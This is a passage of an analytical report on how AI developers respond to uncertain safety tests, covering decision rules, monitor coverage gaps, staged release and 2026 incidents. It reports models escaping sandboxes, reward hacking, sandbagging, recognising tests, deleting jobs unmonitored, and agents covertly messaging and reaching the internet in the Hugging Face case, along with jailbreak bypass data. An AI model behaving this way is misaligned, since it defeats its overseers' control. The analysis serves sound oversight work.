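Under minimax regret, the best policy is a hold after a flag and safeguards after a pass. This policy is also narrowly the best on average if the three situations are equally likely, at 5.62 units against 5.80 without the safeguards. But if the company puts the chance of a good test at 50% and splits the rest evenly, releasing without restrictions after a pass is slightly better, at 4.83 against 5.04. If the chance of a bad test is 50%, minimum safeguards are worth using only if the company thinks they would fail in less than 40% of the cases where the test is bad.

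Under minimax, the company would release without restrictions after a pass, because the largest loss is then 7.75 instead of 8.90. This is a strange result for a rule people think of as cautious, and it arises because minimax accounts only for the situation in which the safeguards barely work. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) reports the standard criticism that minimax is unreasonably pessimistic and can lead to pathological choices, and prefers minimax regret when probabilities are hard to assign.

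In other cases minimax favours a hold. Suppose the company's staff agree only that a model has between a 2% and a 30% chance of being dangerous. Release could then lose from 2 to 30 units and intermediate safeguards from 2.6 to 11, while a hold always loses 10, which is the smallest worst-case loss. But the largest regret is 20 for release, 8 for the hold and only 1 for the safeguards, so minimax regret clearly favours the safeguards. People who disagree about this model may agree on all the facts and differ only in whether they want to limit the worst loss or the largest regret.

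Minimax regret also favors partial release. Manski shows that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments should give each to some people when it isn't clear which is better, because this limits the damage from either mistake. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that if the largest regrets from giving everyone the same treatment are A for one treatment and B for the other, the best split reduces the largest regret to AB/(A + B). A company that could only release or hold the model just described would withhold it from about 71% of its customers, which would reduce its largest regret from 8 units to 20 × 8/28, or about 5.7.

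The argument holds only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. This is roughly true of an assistant that deletes its own customer's logs, but false of a model that can write attack code, since one malicious customer among the 29% could harm all the others.

If the test gives a numerical result instead of a pass or a flag, the company can also decide how much weight to give it. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews a theorem by the economist Jörg Stoye about a study whose subjects may differ from the people a policy will affect. When the possible bias is small compared with the random noise, the minimax-regret rule follows the result as if there were no bias. As the possible bias grows, the rule responds less and less sharply to the result, until it ignores the data and splits evenly between the two options.

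In the simplest version, the first change comes when the possible bias exceeds about 1.25 standard errors. As a loose analogy, the office assistant's 3 bad results in 100 have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the company could take the figure at face value if the bias were at most about 2.1 points. More testing makes the same bias matter more because it shrinks the standard error. With 30 bad results in 1,000, the limit would be about 0.7 points.

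Opocher also writes that waiting for significance at the conventional 5% level before acting is equivalent to weighting regret from acting wrongly about 102 times as heavily as regret from wrongly failing to act. A company that held a model only after statistically significant evidence of danger would be giving that much more weight to unnecessary holds than to failures to hold a dangerous model, a ratio few companies would defend if asked to state it.

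All these rules depend on which possibilities the company lists, and none can correct for a possibility that nobody thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that an unrealistically short list can make reasonable actions look inferior in every case. If the company lists only the good test, minimum safeguards look like pure waste. If it adds the bad test but not shared failure, the list includes all the evidence for minimum safeguards but omits the main evidence against them. Under minimax, the company would then choose them, but it would choose differently once it added shared failure.

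### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A hold can also give the company time to learn more before it takes a step it can't undo. Economists first worked this out for the development of wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment can't be reversed, and there is a chance to learn more.

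Releasing a model has uncertain effects, and it is irreversible if the company publishes the weights or if serious harm occurs before it can withdraw the model. But the company may not learn more by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the original argument for delaying land development assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. A company that delays a launch can't be sure that a better test will become available.

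Suppose the company discovers that its test is bad just after a model has passed. The model has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, and with intermediate safeguards the expected loss is 4.3 units. A short delay would lose 2.5 units but might produce a perfect test. With that test, the company could release a safe model without restrictions and hold a dangerous one, which would lose another 10 units, so the expected loss after the delay would be 0.8. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of getting the perfect test is above 71%. If the safeguards fail along with the old test, not waiting is much worse, so a 37% chance is enough.

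A company that still trusted its old test would not wait, because it would estimate the expected loss from release at 0.6 units, less than the 2.5 units it would lose by waiting.

How the company uses the time also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and may delay progress by at most 12 months. In the main scenario, the most advanced model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety research. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to that research, it would need at least 17 months to close the gap. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development would normally take and the 12 months of allowed delay. It can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

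If research is just productive enough for a plan that puts safety work before development, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and concern a pause in development rather than a deployment hold. But Gan points out that a pause without safety research builds no protection, and that models already in use remain dangerous while it lasts. Both points also apply to a deployment hold.

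Releasing a technology slowly is another way to learn whether it is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a new technology that industries can adopt at different times, and that some adopters would be unable to abandon if it proved harmful. They find that adoption should be gradual, even for a risk-neutral planner, and should speed up as time passes without a disaster. Under their formula, if there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming and it would take a year on average to appear, a year without one lowers that chance to about 3.9%. They also find that it may help to ban the technology from the industries where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen.

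That account of learning is too optimistic for some AI risks. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that the chance of a disaster becoming apparent doesn't depend on how many industries use the technology. But a model that misbehaves only once it has broad access would, like a safe model, cause no incidents during a year of use by a small group of early customers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from the passage of time and from use. They find that when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much the company discounts harm to others, the policy with the best guarantee is a cap on how quickly the company may expand the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For a frontier model, this would resemble a staged release with binding limits. But the guarantee doesn't cover a misjudged test, because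 the regulator in their model interprets its evidence correctly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, partly because people learned so much about the technology from continued scaling.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar comparison for businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. According to the paper, waiting preserves a firm's options but teaches it nothing about its own operations, while a pilot provides that knowledge for a limited sum. The paper adds a condition from earlier research, that the possible loss must be bounded. Trying the office assistant with 200 customers would probably meet this condition, but trying a model that might copy itself to outside computers would not, however few customers took part.

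### What graceful degradation requires

A response policy degrades gracefully if its expected loss rises slowly and stays below a limit set in advance when the test is worse than the company believes. This assumes the company keeps applying the policy unchanged. The limit is necessary because a policy's loss can be stable and still be too high. For example, holding every model loses 10 units however bad the test is.

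How fast the loss rises depends on what the company does with the models that the test gets wrong. When sensitivity falls, some dangerous models pass that would have been flagged, so

extra loss = fall in sensitivity × p × (loss on a dangerous model that passes − loss on one that the test flags)

where p is the prior. With a hold after a flag and release after a pass, the difference in brackets is 100 − 10, or 90 units. Safeguards after a pass reduce it to 32 − 10, or 22. If they fail along with the test, it goes back up to 82.

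Similarly, if the test raises more false alarms than believed, the extra loss is the rise in the false-alarm rate, times 1 − p, times the difference between the loss on a safe model that the test flags and the loss on one it passes. The table shows each policy's extra loss for every 10 percentage points by which the test is worse than believed.

| Policy | More misses, safeguards work | More misses, safeguards fail on missed models | More false alarms |
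|---|---|---|---|
| Hold after a flag, release after a pass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards after a flag, release after a pass | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Hold after a flag, safeguards after a pass | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Safeguards whatever the result | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hold whatever the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A graded response to flags makes false alarms much less harmful but does little about misses. Minimum safeguards make misses much less harmful, provided they work on the models that the test missed, but do little about false alarms. A company that calls its policy graded may therefore have protected itself against only one kind of error. If it grades only its response to flags, that error is false alarms, which harm its own business.

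Suppose the company sets its loss limit at 5 units, which is what it would lose with no test and working safeguards on every model. If it holds flagged models and releases the rest without safeguards, it stays within the limit as long as the test's sensitivity is at least 61%. Adding working safeguards to the models that pass lowers that minimum to 16%. If those safeguards fail on the models the test misses, the minimum rises to 78%, higher than with no safeguards.

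## How much do intermediate safeguards protect when a test has missed a danger?

If the office-assistant company's test misses most dangerous models, putting safeguards on every model that passes is worthwhile if the safeguards' leakage is 30%, but not if it is 90%. The company can't easily measure which figure is closer to the actual leakage.

Developers do publish evidence on parts of the problem. A monitor prevents harm only if it runs on the traffic in question, recognises the harmful act and intervenes in time. So, roughly,

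leakage = 1 − (share covered × share recognised × share stopped in time)

A monitor that covers 95% of use, recognises 90% of harmful acts and stops 80% of those in time prevents 68% of the harm. The other 32% gets through even though each rate is fairly high.

### Monitoring

Filters against misuse check what people ask and what the model answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to judge each exchange, which is quick to set up but needs a lot of computing when traffic is heavy. A language model trained for the job needs less computing but takes longer to develop. A probe, a very simple program that monitors the model's internal activity, adds almost no delay but may work poorly on cases unlike its training examples.

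Developers often layer these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers that pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model that then decides whether to block the answer. This saves computing, but it makes the filter depend on the tests, because OpenAI runs it in the fields where it already expects danger. If testers have missed a dangerous ability in another field, the filter will let conversations in that field through.

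The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured how well Astra's protections recognise dangerous biology requests. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Actual leakage could be higher than the remaining 17%, because an attacker can rephrase a refused question and try again, or lower, because an attacker probably needs many useful answers to get anywhere. OpenAI is counting on the need for many answers, and worries less about a single response that gets past one layer.

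Attackers can still get past these filters with enough effort. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual troublemaker, but probably not an organised group.

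To catch misaligned behaviour, a monitor has to judge the model's reasoning and actions. AISI reports that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

Some monitors can block an action, while others can only raise an alert. OpenAI's misalignment monitor runs while Astra works and can pause or end a conversation when it finds something serious, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from customers' own software, the monitor can only send an alert. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a stricter system for its hacking tests, in which a classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

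If the office assistant deletes a log, an alert a minute later comes too late for that log but might save the next one. A block would save both, but each false alarm would interrupt a customer's work. The company could reasonably block the few actions that nobody can undo and settle for alerts on the rest. Even alerts aren't cheap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of Astra's tool use when outside customers use it.

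### Gaps in coverage

Even a good classifier gives no protection against dangerous traffic it isn't run on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the company was checking with after-the-fact monitors.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-mode output from common agent software | The model's output | All |
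| Other reasoning-mode output with signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that the company sampled at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, even a perfect classifier would miss an isolated harmful act 99.8% of the time. If the company sampled each action independently, a model could take about 350 harmful actions before there was a 50% chance that at least one had been checked.

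Detection was slow in practice too. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the incident. In another case, an unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's most sensitive computing clusters, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

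The largest known gap involved Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes the details from the company's August risk report, and the commentary for security specialists gives matching figures. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could stop even an amateur with bad intentions.

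A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of what the filters flagged. The missing log probably helps to explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in the middle of that period without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It now says that the risk from its models in February was low rather than very low.

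Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the model. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

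So the gap probably did no harm, though the evidence depends heavily on what one AI model flagged. Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, whereas serious help with a weapon would take sustained work. That argument is a little less reassuring because the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges.

An average leakage figure can hide a gap like this. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks but doesn't run on a tenth of the traffic. If attackers are spread evenly across the traffic, 14.5% of harmful requests get through, but if they all find the unfiltered tenth, every request does. Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

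This failure was unrelated to whether a model could recognise a test, and it would have raised leakage for every dangerous model, not just those a test had missed. A company can look for such gaps by sending harmless trial requests through every route into the model and checking that the filter responds. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

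### Models that are harder to monitor

Astra raises the possibility that a monitor and a test will both fail on the same model. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Astra's written reasoning generally gives a monitor less information than Sol's, and Astra has more control over what that reasoning contains.

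The decline doesn't affect every kind of monitoring. Monitors that read only actions did somewhat better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's standard tests. Monitors that also read the reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, though they still did better than the action-only monitors. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, a specialised monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of it. OpenAI's production system was less dependable at treating such cases as urgent. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model sandbagging covertly.

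This partly helps the office-assistant company, because a monitor can detect the model deleting a log even if the model writes little or nothing about its reasons. Sandbagging would make a capability test miss a danger, but it involves no such visible action. A model that can hide a skill from its testers may also be able to hide the sandbagging from the monitor.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to be too alarmed by the findings: they came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra did better than Sol in tests of whether models respect restrictions. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that it voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. Apollo therefore thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence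 about the model's alignment in either direction. If a developer accepts a weaker monitor because test results are good, the monitor gives less protection when those tests have missed a danger.

AISI's own tests, as well as one developer's reports, show the decline. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers' ability to monitor reasoning might be fragile. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. OpenAI has said it won't accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

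Anthropic thinks its safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment that it hasn't discovered. The blogger thezvi (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that if Anthropic had failed to detect the misalignment, it probably wouldn't have stopped the harm either. This is a strong objection to relying on monitors for subtle behaviour, such as doing safety research badly on purpose. It is a weaker objection to a rule that stops the office assistant from deleting any log.

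### Restricted access

A developer can check who its customers are before giving them a model, or before unlocking the abilities that are easiest to abuse. OpenAI does the latter with Astra by letting security researchers verify their identity and apply for a programme that relaxes some of the cybersecurity filters. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a vulnerability was exploitable, compared with 92% for the version available through the programme. The filters keep most of this ability from the public. Once OpenAI relaxes them, it relies much more on the identity check, though monitoring continues and the relaxed version still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests.

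A model's ability to recognize tests can't defeat an identity check, because the check is on the user. This makes restricted access one of the more independent protections against misuse. But a company that doesn't know its model can write attack code will see no reason to vet users, unless it restricts access as a minimum safeguard regardless of test results.

Restricted access can also fail in ordinary ways, such as through stolen accounts or careless suppliers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 about a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without its blocking filters for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within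 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights. The case shows that the people using a model may not match the list of approved customers, though a single case can't establish how often this happens.

The checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some who would have used the model well won't qualify. The Frontier Model Forum points out that close monitoring may also be unsuitable for customers with classified or otherwise sensitive work. Yet these customers may have the best reasons for wanting the full model.

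Vetting customers protects against a model's misaligned actions only by reducing the number of customers exposed. Those who still have access may be at greater risk, because trusted customers often get a version with fewer protections. For example, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extensive filters and offers Mythos 5 by invitation without the cybersecurity safeguards.

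Restricting what the model can reach is more useful here. A company can run a model in a sandbox isolated from sensitive systems, deny it access to certain files, or require a person's approval before it runs code. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such limits can contain the damage even if other safeguards fail.

Intermediate safeguards still depend on the company setting them up correctly and knowing how capable the model is. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found that models had exploited various faults in its sandboxes, though none led to a breach of outside systems. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. So if a capability test underestimates a model's hacking skill, the company may also overestimate how well its sandbox will contain the model.

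Customer vetting doesn't cover a developer's own use of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't yet have made those deployments very hard to shut down. The four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn before approving the use of any of their private information.

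Anthropic also has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. The Next Web reports that it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and hasn't been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Customers can't misuse Model 2, but it can still do damage inside the company. A deployment hold doesn't protect against such damage unless it also covers internal use.

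### Staged release

Early users in a staged release bring real work that a test can't reproduce, with odd file names, contradictory instructions and half-finished projects. Some harmful uses appear only when the public gets access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, including hacking, surveillance and scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

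Finding such operations can require time as well as people using the model. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests, each of which might have seemed harmless alone. To do more of this, it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers expected it to keep nothing and won't like the change.

A trial without incidents suggests an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

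Suppose the office-assistant company tries the model with 200 customers, who run 50 sessions each, and every session is logged. If none of the 10,000 sessions contains an incident, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.03%. Once the company reaches a million sessions a day, a rate at that limit would mean 300 incidents a day.

A company can use the same rule to judge how fast to expand. After n clean sessions, the next m sessions could still bring about 3m/n incidents on average. That is 3 incidents if the next stage is the same size as the last, and 30 if it has ten times as many sessions. That risk may be acceptable for deleted logs, which the company could restore from backups, but it is a poor basis for releasing a model if even one incident could be catastrophic.

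The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every incident. If it notices only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 0.06%. If it checks just 0.2% of the sessions, it has examined only 20, and the limit rises to about 14%. Repeated sessions with one customer, like repeated runs of one test scenario, may not be independent. If the problem depends on how a customer organises its files, the company effectively has only 200 independent trials, so up to 1.5% of customers could have the problem.

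Rare triggers are harder to catch in a trial. Suppose the assistant misbehaves only when given an unusual combination of instructions, which occurs about once in a million sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of including it, while full release would produce about one case a day. The rule of three still holds here, since one in a million is well below its upper limit. It fails if the combination never occurs among early customers but is common among later ones, as when a trial limited to a few law firms wouldn't reveal what the assistant does in a hospital.

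A limited trial fails most badly if the model itself behaves differently at small scale. The model might act well until it has access to something worth taking, or until it concludes that nobody is watching closely. Malicious users also have every reason to wait for the public launch. In either case, the early sessions aren't a fair sample of the later ones, and a larger trial of the same kind won't fix that.

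A company can get some of the benefit of a trial without putting anyone at risk. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it attempt 54,218 coding tasks that staff had given to other models, while another model simulated the results of its actions. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. Sol had 73 flags. At Astra's rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would produce no flags more than half the time.

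OpenAI found no cases in its most serious category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 55 in every million tasks. This bound holds only if the monitor can recognise such a plan and the replays resemble real work.

Staging a release works only if the developer can stop or go back. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for everyone. Once the weights are published, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a little harmful retraining can rapidly undo a model's safety training. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to use it, so the developer can't return to an earlier stage once the weights are public.

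### Mandatory investigation

An investigation can show whether the company should tighten or relax its other safeguards, but only if it finds evidence that the original test couldn't provide.

For the office assistant, investigators could first check whether the three prompts asked for a tidy folder. They could then restart each scenario just before the deletion and change one detail at a time, such as removing any request for a tidy folder or making the log record someone else's mistake. If the model deletes only the logs that reveal its own mistakes, tidiness is no longer a good explanation. Anthropic has been using similar replays, together with interpretability tools, to study the summer incidents.

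Investigators can also try to reproduce the cause of an incident. Anthropic suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the incidents. The model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before the extra training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't prove that it did so in the incidents.

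Work like this takes weeks or months. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and its alignment investigation was still open on 31 August. By then it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some remained paused. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests after reporting an incident in early August. It could resume most of its testing only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI was also strengthening its security during those two months, so the delay doesn't show exactly how long an investigation takes, but it suggests that a 30-day deadline would often be tight.

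Problems that a company spots early can take much less time to fix. In February, Anthropic noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to exploit its reward system during training. The company went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

A faulty test can still reveal a real problem. AISI describes a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. The behaviour matters outside testing because a customer could just as easily give a model an impossible task.

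Investigators make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss, which is probably even more necessary for people with a launch date to meet.

Running another test of the same kind adds no information if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, even if it is convenient because the company already has the equipment. Suppose a test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones has flagged the assistant, and the chance that it is dangerous is now 28%. A second test that makes the same mistakes will flag the assistant again, and the chance will still be 28%. If the second test is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, another flag raises the chance to 58% and a pass lowers it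 to 13%. Under the company's assumed costs, it should hold the assistant after a second flag and release it with intermediate safeguards after a pass.

Replaying real customers' tasks, with their permission, might be different enough. The company mainly doubts whether its invented scenarios resemble ordinary work, and replays would address that directly. OpenAI checked the realism of its own replays by having a model pick the genuine record from each pair. The model wrongly picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if replays were indistinguishable from genuine records.

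All of this assumes that something has prompted an investigation. A test that misses a danger won't prompt one, so a monitor, a user or the damage itself has to. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three may rely on the same evidence, including the model's written reasoning, so they can all become less effective if that reasoning reveals less.

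Anthropic learned of several of its problems from an outside tip, visible damage or another company's disclosure, not from its monitors. These cases probably make monitoring look worse than it is, since an attack that a monitor stops is less likely to become a well-known incident. The office-assistant company should still give customers an easy way to report a missing log and require an investigation of each report, even if the model passed every test.

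## What did developers do when results were ambiguous or alarming?

Anthropic and OpenAI have faced decisions like the office-assistant company's several times since May 2025. Most of the restrictions they placed on customers followed findings about what a model could do. Findings about how a model behaved had weaker consequences, at least until OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

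### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not settled whether the model could give serious help to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic used them for Opus 4 and called this "precautionary and provisional", in a passage that a reader quotes under the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

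Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards. It could do so without a hold because it had started building them early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began the work in anticipation of later models, although Sonnet 3.7 didn't require it. Outsiders could earn a bounty for defeating the filters. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to steal.

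Anthropic aimed the filters at long, detailed help with a weapon, not at single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It expected them to use a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some questions from honest users. It also said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

For customers, a model that had reached ASL-3 was no different from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. By describing the model in the second way, Anthropic could reverse its response later and didn't have to settle before launch whether the model had actually reached ASL-3.

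In February 2026, Anthropic still described its biology results as ambiguous. The company had learned, however, that its response was incomplete from the start. The Next Web reports that the failure that left contractors' conversations unfiltered for eleven months began the same month Anthropic introduced the safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

There was much less doubt about Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. In a separate risk report, the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

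Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered the model to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also offered it to an approved list of organisations. According to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, so that they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools.

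Anthropic gave up most of its potential sales, and everyone outside the list had no access. That included security teams that needed to find flaws as much as the partners did but were less important to the internet.

Access widened fairly quickly. Anthropic expanded it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company also says it developed the Fable models, which have filters in the riskiest areas, to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly. Fable 5 came out in June, so the public waited about two months for a model of this class. In November, versions without the filters were still available only to vetted organisations.

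The page also records that US export controls, rather than Anthropic's own rules, made the successor model, Mythos 5, unavailable until the government let Anthropic restore access for some American organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take its models offline.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

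### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore concluded that Sol did not reach Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI also warned in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

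At first only a small group of partners could use Sol. OpenAI had shown US government officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and says it began with a limited preview "at their request". Several news outlets also reported that the government had asked for the restriction. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved customers one at a time.

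OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but it had good reason to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic's models. In its announcement, OpenAI also attributed the phased release partly to uncertainty about what the tests could show. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI does by choice when it doubts a test.

OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer networks, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. The delay here was 13 days. The government cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the model became generally available two days later.

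The later problems came from Sol's behaviour. It took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking exercise in July, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports, and also took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Both incidents happened during tests, where limiting the number of customers offers no protection.

### The Hugging Face incident and the training pause

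In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Many copies of a model, called agents, worked on separate tasks, often with no internet access and no permitted way to communicate. They found ways to leave notes for one another in a service that stored software packages, and to make this service send requests to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May.

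An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but testing continued. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes, and the hacking tests resumed. The leaders handling the crash didn't know about the agents' message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another one.

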